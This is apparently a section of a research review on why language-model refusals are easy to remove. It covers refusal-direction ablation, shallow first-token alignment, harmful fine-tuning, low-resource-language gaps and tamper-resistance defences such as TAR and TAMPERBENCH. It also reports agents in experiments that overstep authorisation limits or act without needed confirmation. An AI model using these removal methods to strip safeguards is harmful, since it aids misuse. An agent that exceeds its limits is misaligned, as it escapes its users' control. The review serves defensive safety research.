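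Wollschläger and colleagues also found directions that did less damage to truthfulness, reducing the loss on TruthfulQA by 40 percent on average. Suppressing the older kind of direction in Gemma 2 9B lowered its score from 61.1 to 52.8, while suppressing the new kind lowered it to 56.7. Some of the lost truthfulness therefore came from imprecise edits. The remaining loss could come from real overlap between refusal and truthfulness, or from edits that are still imprecise. The researchers acknowledge that they used the same target replies in every search, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

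If a refusal direction stood for harm rather than refusal, a model without it might no longer recognise harmful requests, and so would have lost some of its understanding. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied this in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the models' internal activity at the end of the user's request with that just before the reply, after the markers that the chat format adds. Because the models had wrongly answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones, the researchers could see whether the activity followed harm or refusal. It mostly followed whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and whether the model would refuse just before the reply.

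They then gave a model a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction could change the answer from no to yes, but strengthening the refusal direction left it at no. Without the added question, strengthening either direction would have made the model refuse, so the different answers are good evidence that the two directions do different things.

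Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had minimal effect on its internal signal for harmfulness. Some jailbreaks also reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A model that no longer refuses may therefore still understand requests and distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones.

They also found that refusal directions for different kinds of harm resemble one another more than the corresponding harmfulness directions do. This may be why Hadetskyi and colleagues could rarely remove refusals about cybersecurity without removing others. Their more selective result on Kimi K2 would not be possible if a single mechanism controlled all of that model's refusals. Kimi K2 is about 14 times as large as the largest model Arditi and colleagues studied, and it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a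 few of its many sub-networks. Either difference might allow refusals to be more specialised, or the selective edit might just have been better.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examines both weights and internal activity and concludes that safety has no linear region separate from the rest of the model. A controllable refusal direction could still exist, because refusing is only part of being safe. Recognising harm and giving careful advice probably draw on the same knowledge as ordinary answers, and it is possible to stop a model refusing without removing either ability. In Tanwar and Atanasova's small reward models, helpfulness and harmlessness shared many influential neurons, which is consistent with this explanation.

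### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that alignment training mostly changes how a model begins its answer to a harmful request. The small Llama 2 chat model, for example, began 96 percent of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

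Starting a reply with a short refusal has a large effect even in a model that never had alignment training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 harmful requests. When its reply began with a short refusal, that rate fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4 percent to between 1 and 14 percent. A model can learn in pretraining that text opening with a refusal rarely goes on to help, so alignment training only has to make that opening likely.

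The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two parts:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, once it has started, continues with probability 0.9. The probability of both is 0.0009, so the model looks very safe. If a small amount of fine-tuning raises the probability of starting to 0.9, the combined probability rises to 0.81, even though the probability of continuing is still 0.9.

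Qi and colleagues found that real models resemble this example. They compared the probabilities that chat models and their base models assign to each token of a harmful answer. These probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The Llama 2 chat model continued harmfully 42 percent of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57 percent of the time when given the first 40.

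Ordinary training methods may teach a model to refuse at the start of a reply but not to stop partway through a harmful one. People who write example replies don't start helping with something dangerous and then refuse halfway, so a model never learns to do this by imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at the start almost never produces the harmful text that would lower its score, so the later parts of a harmful answer receive little correction.

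If refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of a response, that would explain why so little fine-tuning removes them. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples changed those tokens the most, and after six updates the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned the model while keeping its probabilities for the first five tokens close to the original, it ended with about 5 percent harmful answers instead of 89. This is strong evidence that the opening matters, although a person who controls the weights has no reason to accept that restriction.

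The account fits a model's behaviour better than its internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless text become easier to tell apart in a model's internal activity as a reply gets longer. The signal is weak at the ordinary words of the reply but becomes clear when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. So a model can continue a harmful answer even though its activity contains the information needed to stop.

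A model also doesn't need a stock phrase to decline a request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four base models on ordinary instructions and a few hundred safety examples. Some versions learned from replies with a standard refusal followed by reasons, and others from the reasons alone. The table shows how often the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B complied with requests from four test sets.

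| Test set | Refusal and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 2% | 6% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, first set | 39% | 71% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, second set | 41% | 60% |

The model trained only on reasons still declined almost all harmful requests, and it answered harmless questions that sounded dangerous much more often. Kim and Kim conclude that training on stock refusals teaches models to react to alarming words. But their results don't refute the first-few-words account, because a reply that opens by calling something illegal also sets its direction in the first few words, and the models trained on reasons resisted jailbreaks only about as well as those trained on full refusals.

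How far safety extends into an answer also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a method that introduces the examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed the text between 20 and 100 tokens into an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. Shallow refusals therefore result at least partly from current training methods.

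### A thin layer over pretraining

The third explanation applies to fine-tuning in general. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose that fine-tuning rarely removes an ability and usually adds what they call a wrapper, a small change that redirects or hides the ability.

The researchers tested this mostly on artificial tasks, where they knew exactly what a model had learned. In one, they trained small models to count how often certain letters appear in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only one of those letters. Some models seemed to lose the original skill, but disabling 5 to 15 neurons improved their performance on it. Retraining also restored the skill much faster than a comparison model could learn it.

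In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write simple English stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. In one model, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12 percent, but after 30 updates of retraining it was back to 56 percent. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12 percent, but reached only 31 percent after the same number of updates. The first model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write twists.

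A model that refuses to explain something resembles one that has stopped writing twists, since it may still have the knowledge. Jain and colleagues therefore warn that people could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. However, their models were tiny compared with chat assistants, and they didn't study refusals. In some cases, fine-tuning with larger updates also changed the models more deeply instead of only adding a wrapper.

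Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a reason why the layer would be thin. A model sees vastly more text in pretraining than in alignment training. They argue that when someone fine-tunes the model again, its fit to each body of data changes in inverse proportion to the amount of that data:

$$N_{\text{pretraining}} \times \Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx N_{\text{alignment}} \times \Delta_{\text{alignment}}$$

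In Ji and colleagues' derivation, a model with 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data moves 10,000 times as far from its alignment data as from its pretraining data. They call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one more. They name the derivation's assumption about how the data are distributed as its main theoretical weakness.

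Their experiments provide moderate support. They saved versions of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning, then tested whether it was easier to train a later version to imitate an earlier one or an earlier version to imitate a later one. Going backwards was easier in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three kinds of data, but some of the differences were tiny. In another experiment, models trained on a larger number of safe examples lost their safety faster at first when they were then trained on unsafe ones. This rebound was stronger in models with more parameters or more pretraining, although the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

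*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual fine-tuning examples. It proposes that the examples that conflict most with an aligned model's predictions move it furthest back towards its pretrained state. This would help explain why a few harmful examples can remove more refusals than a large collection of harmless ones.

Elasticity explains well why knowledge survives, but it isn't specific to refusals. Ji and colleagues found the same pull back toward the pretrained state with ordinary instruction data, and they saw the rebound when they trained models to continue film reviews positively and then negatively. If alignment training is a thin layer, instruction-following is part of that layer too. A model that actually returned to its pretrained state would lose its helpfulness along with its refusals.

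Something like that may have happened to the models that Halloran fine-tuned mostly on book text. Yang and colleagues' training examples were harmful, but each was a question with a direct answer, so fine-tuning could remove the refusals while still rewarding the model for following instructions. If this is right, helpfulness survives fine-tuning largely because people choose training data that preserve it.

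### How well the accounts fit the removal results

The clearest evidence for a refusal direction comes from ablation. It uses no new training data that could keep a model helpful, yet Halloran's ordinary chat models lost most of their refusals and still followed instructions as well as before. This result doesn't follow from elasticity, because ablation isn't further training. It is compatible with the first-few-words account, but that account doesn't explain what inside the model produces those words.

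Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions can also make a model less likely to refuse. This is easy to explain if safety training changes the model only superficially, or if refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, which training on any new style of answer is likely to disturb. The existence of a refusal direction doesn't explain it.

Two of the awkward results probably come from overlap between refusal and other activity, or from refusal having multiple mechanisms. In Young's comparison, the models that changed most on harmless requests also kept the most refusals. That is expected where refusal is spread over several directions, because suppressing one leaves others working, and a poorly aimed edit also changes unrelated activity. Fafuła's ablated models became more optimistic about share prices on a task the originals never refused. In the toy example, an edit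 barely affects a request with no refusal signal, so either the financial prompts produced some activity along the refusal direction or the edits changed something other than refusal.

None of the accounts explains well why reasoning models kept most of their refusals after ablation in Halloran's study. One plausible explanation is that a reasoning model may write hundreds of words before its answer, so its state just before the first word could matter less, and a refusal can still start at many later points. A simpler explanation, also plausible, is that Halloran's procedure suited those models badly.

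For ordinary chat models, the accounts are compatible and may describe successive steps. The model detects that a request is harmful, a refusal signal forms just before the reply, the signal makes a stock refusal opening likely, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. Suppressing the signal or changing the opening interrupts this sequence. The model retains what it learned about the subject and its ability to interpret the request and write an answer, because none of these depends on the refusal.

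Training produces this sequence, so developers could try to change it. They might teach a model to switch to refusing at any point in an answer, or make refusal overlap with abilities that a misuser needs, so that removing refusal damages those abilities. But overlap may not be reliable protection, since Wollschläger and colleagues avoided part of the damage to truthfulness just by finding a better direction.

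## Whether helpfulness generalizes more robustly than harmlessness

If refusing depends on one internal signal and a few opening words, harmlessness may be more fragile than helpfulness, but the evidence for this is mixed. There is fairly good evidence that models remain helpful on unfamiliar requests but stop being careful. However, a direct test of whether helpfulness survives further training and harmlessness doesn't found the opposite.

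### Refusals in other languages

In 2023 Wei and colleagues called one way that safety training fails "mismatched generalization". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises the idea: a model learns its general abilities from a huge amount of data but its safety behaviour from much less, so the safety behaviour may be tied to the patterns it saw in training. For example, a model that has read plenty of Swahili, but learned from refusals that were nearly all in English, may understand a harmful request in Swahili well enough to answer it without having learned to decline it. Wei and colleagues distinguished this from competing objectives, where a request puts a model's helpfulness training in conflict with its safety training.

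Testing models in different languages is a good way to check the idea, because researchers can translate harmless requests too and see whether models also respond worse to those. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the languages most common on the web, 78.9 percent in a middle group and 43.9 percent in the rarest group, which includes Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. In the rarest group, they refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests on average. The drop varied a lot between models. Gemma 2 9B still refused 70.3 percent of harmful requests in the rarest languages, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 28.8 percent.

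The models' internal activity still contained much of the information they needed to refuse. Aziz and colleagues found a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the ten most common languages, and it separated them well in most of the others too. But the signal was weaker in the rarest languages, so harmful requests often didn't reach the level that normally accompanies a refusal. Strengthening the signal restored many refusals, which suggests that the failure was largely in the step from recognising harm to declining. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports the compatible result that safety learned from widely used languages doesn't transfer reliably to others without some training examples in them.

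Aziz and colleagues counted refusals, but a model that agrees to answer a harmless question in Khmer may still answer it badly. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, come closer to testing whether ability carries over to other languages. They gave ten models requests that each named a web page the model could fetch before answering. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9 percent of harmful requests in English and 67.4 percent in six other languages.

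Four closed models fetched the page for about 95 percent of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for harmful requests the rate rose from 39.1 percent in English to 73.3 percent in Igbo. The models therefore weren't just using the tool more often for everything. Poor translation explains little of the increase. Among the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check on meaning, the average increase across all ten models was 23.3 points, compared with 27.5 for the full set.

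The effect of language on harmful answers depended on how well a model knew the language. After the closed models fetched a page, 46.5 percent of their answers were harmful in the English condition, compared with 67.2 percent for requests in Chinese and Hindi and 60.7 percent for requests in four less common languages. A judge is unlikely to call an incoherent answer harmful, so these models probably kept much of their competence while losing some of their caution. For four small open models, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3 percent in English to 52.7 percent in the less common languages, mainly because the models failed to understand the requests.

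That fall could easily be mistaken for safety. Nawal and colleagues examined harmless answers that the small models gave when told to reply in Chinese or Hindi, and found that only 40 percent were real refusals. About half either made excuses about the language or didn't do the task. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, likewise warns that tests may overestimate how well a model refuses, because safety and language proficiency are intertwined.

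Mismatched generalization therefore describes capable models better than weak ones, which lose both behaviours at once. The size of the mismatch also varies. Gemma 4 31B fetched the page for 34 percent of harmful requests in English and 35 to 47 percent in the other languages, a much smaller change than in most of the models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgments, found that safeguards outside English tended to lag only slightly. The lag varied by type of harm, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property.

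### Careful action on new tasks

For an agent, being safe often means doing a legitimate task carefully, for example by warning a user before saving personal data. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested whether this care carries over to new tasks. They trained agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety rules or one that ignored them, then measured how much each agent's actions differed from its teacher's.

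One agent was a small neural network flying a simulated drone. Its safe teachers either avoided banned areas or coped with disturbances. The other agent was a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which handled customer records and learned from GPT-5.2. Lower numbers in the table mean closer imitation, and only numbers for the same agent are comparable.

| Agent | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
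|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Drone | Avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone | Copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Language model | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

On tasks seen in training, the language model imitated both teachers about equally well. On new tasks, it imitated the teacher that ignored safety almost as well as before, but its error in imitating the safe teacher rose by more than half.

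Slutzky and colleagues argue that better training may not fully solve this, because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of tasks:

$$L = \max \frac{\text{difference between the right actions}}{\text{difference between the tasks}}$$

If a drone's destination moves one metre east, its best route in open air also shifts by about a metre, so the ratio of route shift to destination shift is 1. But if the move makes it shorter to pass a banned area on the other side, the route might shift by 20 metres, and the ratio is 20. An agent can guess the open-air route from similar routes it has seen, but guessing this way near the banned area could send the drone straight through it.

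The proof covers only a simple mathematical control system under several technical conditions, and even then it does not guarantee a higher constant for the safe agent in every case, although the constant was always higher in simulations of that system. The experiments used only imitation, so an agent that learned from the consequences of its own actions might do better. Imitation error also doesn't measure harm, since an agent can differ from a safe teacher in ways that don't matter.

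*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a more encouraging result about training agents to respect limits. Its agents did tasks where they could profit by breaking a limit on what they were authorised to use. Training only on the task made agents better at authorised work but also led to more profitable violations. Agents with safety training committed fewer violations on 24 new tasks, including when the researchers reworded the limit or set a separate one for each account. When the researchers raised the limit, these agents used the extra permission and got more real work done than the untrained model.

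The new tasks in that study all involved some version of the same rule, so they were probably closer to the training tasks than a new kind of danger would be. Still, the agents evidently learned more than a fixed phrase or a general reluctance to act. Safe behaviour can carry over to new tasks when the training makes clear what the limit means, though perhaps not as far as the ability to do the task does.

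### Plaut's test of later training

None of this shows what happens when a developer keeps training the model. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals in chat models, so Plaut (2026) expected that training agents to be helpful would make them much less safe. He tested this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools.

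In ToolEmu, safety mostly means taking care with legitimate requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. An original Qwen model guessed a new dose and entered it in the record, scoring 3 out of 3 for helpfulness but only 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose and the drug, and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Refusing isn't always safe, because some tasks are emergencies, and refusing to send firefighters to a burning building may be one of the most dangerous options.

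The original models were unsafe because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information, so Plaut had to make them safe before he could test whether safety lasted. He collected attempts at the tasks from 27 models and had two judge models score each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness. He then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two attempts without a separate reward model. He trained some models for safety first and then helpfulness, some in the opposite order, and others for only one goal.

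Half of the tasks were used for training and half for testing. Each model was tested by the judge whose scores it had not learned from, so exploiting one judge's quirks would not have been enough to score well.

To measure how much safety lasted, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

$$\text{persistence of safety} = \frac{\text{safety}_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{\text{safety}_{\text{safety only}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

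Suppose a model scores 2.5 for safety after safety training alone and 1.5 after helpfulness training alone (these scores are invented). If it scores 2.3 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, the persistence of safety is (2.3 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5) = 0.8, so 80 percent of the gain has lasted. A value of 0 would mean the helpfulness training had erased the gain. Persistence of helpfulness is calculated the same way, with the two goals swapped.

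On average, 84 percent of the safety gain lasted through helpfulness training, both with the usual limit on how far a model may move from its starting point and with a looser one. Individual models kept between 64 percent and about 100 percent of the gain. Helpfulness lasted far less well when safety training came second, with an average persistence of 4 percent under the usual limit and 11 percent under the looser one.

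Plaut says his work is "a new axis of analysis, not … a contradiction" of the research on chat models. His agents learned to check before acting, which is quite different from declining a harmful request. His helpfulness training also didn't use examples chosen to make the models unsafe, as an attack would, and in his data an attempt's helpfulness score was almost unrelated to its safety score. That may help explain why safety survived helpfulness training, but it doesn't explain why helpfulness didn't survive when safety training came second, because the same was true in that case.

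### How much the helpfulness training did

The average scores suggest a less exciting explanation. The table averages Plaut's results across the four models and both judges, using the looser setting.

| Training | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
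| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |

Safety training raised the safety score by about a point, but helpfulness training didn't raise the helpfulness score. The safety gain may have lasted mainly because the later training was weak.

The original models may have had little left to learn about being helpful from these examples, but that can't fully explain the result. Helpfulness had fallen to 1.48 after safety training, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet the second stage recovered less than a fifth of the loss. Plaut raises the possibility that his helpfulness training was ineffective in general, which he doubts but hasn't ruled out.

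The low persistence of helpfulness also needs careful interpretation, because the first stage had not made the models any more helpful. Safety training therefore reduced the helpfulness that the developers had already given them. That is still a striking result for anyone who believes helpfulness is robust, since a short round of training unintentionally removed a good part of it.

Across all of Plaut's training combinations, models that became safer generally became less helpful, and training for both goals together led to another compromise between them. The conflict isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.1, whose attempts were among the training examples, scored well on both. An agent can often be both safe and fairly helpful by looking up what it needs and then offering the user clear options. Plaut's models didn't learn to do this consistently, perhaps partly because he had fewer examples for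 the combined training.

The results come from one set of tasks and one training method, and none of the four models was close to the state of the art. They are good evidence that safety doesn't always disappear under later training, but much weaker evidence that it lasts better than helpfulness, because the two kinds of training were so unequal in strength.

### Harmless models on trick questions

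Another result from 2026 seems to favour harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova gave their small reward models four tests in which one reply follows an instruction and the other looks helpful but doesn't follow it. The models trained only for harmlessness chose the right reply 64 to 74 percent of the time. Those trained only for helpfulness chose it 21 to 41 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive replies.

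A simpler explanation is that these models had learned to mark down anything that looked helpful. That habit works well when the reply that looks more helpful is the wrong choice, but it would explain why the same models did much worse than guessing on ordinary instruction-following. When a safe question merely contained alarming words, they correctly preferred an answer over a refusal only 6 percent of the time.

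The numbers fit this explanation quite well. Always choosing the reply that the helpfulness-trained models rejected would have given scores between 59 and 79 percent on the four tricky tests, about the same range as the harmlessness-trained models' scores. When the researchers disabled the neurons most associated with harmlessness, scores on the tricky tests fell by 7 to 12 points, while scores on two ordinary instruction-following tests rose by about 18 points. Both changes moved scores closer to what guessing would give, as we would expect if a general bias against helpful-looking replies had weakened.

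Training on both goals together gives a fairer test. Tanwar and Atanasova took the comparisons that at least one single-goal model had judged correctly and counted how many a model trained for both also got right. The average was 57 percent on helpfulness tasks and 62 percent on harmlessness tasks, so neither goal clearly suffered more. For both goals, the joint models kept simple habits, such as refusing offensive requests, much better than finer judgments. Because the goals were trained together, these results don't show which would last longer if the other were trained later.

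### Why refusals look more fragile

Answers can stay usable in a language where refusals weaken, and the most natural explanation is that pretraining supports helpfulness almost everywhere. A model learns to understand and write Igbo from ordinary text, and alignment training only has to make it use that ability to answer. The model learns refusal later, as an exception and from fewer examples, which fits the view that alignment is a thin layer over pretraining.

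But the drone's small neural network had no pretraining text to support ordinary flying, and safe flying was still much harder to extend to new destinations than ordinary flying. Some of the difficulty can therefore come from the safe behaviour itself. If Slutzky and colleagues are right about the cause, developers could face this difficulty even with as much training data for safety as for everything else.

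Another explanation is that people who alter models usually want to remove refusals and keep the model useful, so they choose methods and training data that do both and abandon attempts that fail. If 100 people remove a model's refusals and publish only the 30 copies that remain as useful as the original, anyone who tests the published copies will find that usefulness always survives, although it survived in only 30 of the 100 attempts. Real attempts do sometimes fail, such as the one in Young's comparison that badly damaged a model's arithmetic.

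This selection effect can't account for everything, because Halloran reported poor results along with good ones, and ablation still left the ordinary chat models about as useful as before. But selection also affects which procedures become popular enough for researchers to test. The best available copy is a good guide to the risk of misuse, but it is weak evidence about whether helpfulness is naturally more robust than harmlessness.

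To settle whether helpfulness generalizes more robustly than harmlessness, researchers would need to try equally hard to remove each behaviour. The removal studies described so far mostly try to remove refusals and then check whether the model is still useful, rather than trying to remove usefulness and checking whether the refusals remain.

Removing helpfulness while keeping harmlessness would probably also be easy. An ordinary assistant follows a rule with two parts, roughly "answer if the request is harmless, and decline if it isn't". Removing refusals changes this rule to "always answer". Changing it to "always decline" would make the model harmless in the narrow sense but almost entirely useless. Arditi and colleagues partly did this by strengthening the refusal direction, which made models refuse harmless requests. Hardly anybody wants a model that refuses everything, so people don't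 share thousands of copies online.

An uncensored model keeps skills that are hard to learn, such as writing a program, while refusing everything takes almost no skill, so a model that always refuses is a poor counterpart to an uncensored one. A fairer experiment would start with one assistant and make two altered copies, using the same number of examples and the same limit on how far the weights can move. Researchers would train one copy to stop refusing while still giving useful answers, and the other to stop giving useful answers while still telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They would report every attempt, then give both copies the same further training to see whether the removed behavior returned.

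Of these studies, Plaut's comes closest to such a test because it also trained agents in the reverse order, helpfulness first and safety second, with the same settings. Helpfulness did worse than safety. But his agents' safety was mostly something other than refusal, and his helpfulness training had little effect to begin with, so the result can't show which behaviour is more robust in a chat model.

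### Ability and habit

Much of the apparent asymmetry between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from comparing an ability with a habit. Helpfulness includes the ability to understand a request and work out an answer, and the habit of trying to, while harmlessness includes the ability to recognise harm and the habit of declining harmful requests.

A model's knowledge and its ability to recognize harmful requests both seem fairly robust. Its knowledge usually survives when someone removes its refusals, and Zhao and colleagues found that much of its internal signal for harmful requests does too. Aziz and colleagues found that much of that signal also carries over to languages in which the model rarely refuses. The habits of helping and refusing seem much easier to change, whether by a little fine-tuning or by altering the refusal direction.

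People who say that helpfulness survives and harmlessness doesn't are often comparing what a model can do with what it tends to do. This distinction matters more to developers than to misusers, who only need a model that can answer and doesn't refuse. For developers, a model that still recognises harm is a starting point for restoring harmlessness.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual one. When a current model knows a language well, its ability to answer tends to carry over to that language more reliably than its habit of refusing. Agents' basic skills can also carry over to new tasks more easily than their careful behaviour. People who deliberately alter a chat model can often remove its refusals while keeping most of its abilities. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that every kind of later training weakens harmlessness faster than helpfulness.

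## Whether refusals can be made harder to remove

Refusals may be easy to remove mainly because of how developers teach them. Ordinary alignment training doesn't reward a model for still refusing after someone changes its weights. Developers could change this, just as staged training has already extended caution further into a model's answers. If refusals also survived tampering, *s* in the formula for misuse cost would fall.

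Other findings suggest a limit to how hard refusals can be made to remove. If Ji and colleagues are right about elasticity, further training first undoes what a model learned from a small amount of data after pretraining. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there may be fundamental limits to how deeply later training can remove unwanted knowledge. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make removal take too much effort to be worthwhile.

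### Training against simulated tampering

The most direct approach is to attack the model while training it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how much harmful ability the attacked model has, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If *θ* stands for the weights, training tries to minimise:

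$$\lambda_1 \times \text{harmful ability of attack}(\theta) \; + \; \lambda_2 \times \text{damage to ordinary abilities of } \theta$$

The two λs set the balance between the goals. Without the second term, the best solution would be to replace the model's weights with random numbers, which would make it resistant to every attack but useless.

The method's success depended heavily on how it measured harmful ability. Henderson and colleagues had earlier tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a chat model, it learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They had more success training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, and this effect eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

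TAR was tested mainly as a way to suppress knowledge, using multiple-choice questions on expert topics that stand in for dangerous ones. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The table shows the share of questions that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered correctly, averaged over up to 26 attacks, most of which ran for hundreds of steps. The last two columns give the model's MMLU score, excluding subjects related to the tested topics.

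| Topic | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other knowledge, no safeguard | Other knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the attacks, the earlier methods left most of the suppressed knowledge recoverable, while TAR kept the model close to guessing. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, far more than the drop ablation caused in the ordinary chat models in Halloran's study. An honest user would therefore lose more performance from TAR than someone who removes ordinary refusals to misuse a model.

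TAR did much less for refusals, making them only slightly more durable. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, found that after five kinds of fine-tuning attack, jailbreak prompts got a harmful answer 63.9 percent of the time from the TAR model and 72.5 percent from the ordinary one. The TAR model's conversation score had fallen from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale before any attack. They also found that TAR held up less well against some attacks unlike those used in its training, though they expect that further training could fix this.

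### Making removal ruin the model

Another approach assumes that people will remove refusals and tries to make the resulting model less useful. Developers would link a model's safeguards to its general ability, so that any training that makes it comply with harmful requests also damages its reasoning and writing. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes one such method, and another from the same year is called Self-Degraded Defense.

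This directly targets *s* in the misuse formula. It doesn't matter if the refusal rate falls to zero, as long as the tampered model is no better than its base model. In principle, this approach could also reduce performance in ordinary use less than TAR does, because it takes effect only when someone tampers with the model.

A defense that damages a model when someone fine-tunes it must do so only when the training is harmful, because honest users fine-tune models too. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records, for example, needs the model to keep working. A little retraining might also undo the damage, as it restored abilities that Jain and colleagues' small models seemed to have lost.

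A test of this approach therefore has to show that attackers can't make the model both compliant and competent, not just that the model refuses at a high rate after an attack.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, ran the broadest outside test of this kind. They subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering each, including harmless fine-tuning that might weaken refusals by accident. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering or related attacks. Hossain and colleagues used the released weights for these five, so the results can't be due to errors in reproducing the defences.

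For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried up to 40 variations and kept the most harmful result. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For example, a model that started at 45 percent had to score at least 40.5 percent after tampering.

All 21 models failed, each with a worst harmfulness score above 0.74. For the unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.88 and 0.93 in smaller trials, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

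The cap on lost ability makes these scores more credible. Without it, a search for the highest harmfulness score can end with a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its ability. When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap, one form of tampering lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 percent to 18 percent. The resulting model scored as harmful on StrongREJECT but probably couldn't have given anyone much practical help. A test without a cap would exaggerate the danger from tampering and miss any benefit from a defence that works by ruining the model.

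The cap doesn't guarantee that a tampered model is still helpful. Hossain and colleagues justify using MMLU-Pro alone on the grounds that when its score fell by at least 10 percent, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, maths and coding did too in 79 to 89 percent of cases. But that doesn't show that the other abilities are preserved when the MMLU-Pro score is stable. In Halloran's study, fine-tuning reduced Llama's instruction-following much more than its MMLU score. A model that writes specific, convincing answers must still follow requests to some extent, so the harmfulness score gives some evidence of instruction-following, although it doesn't establish that the answers are correct.

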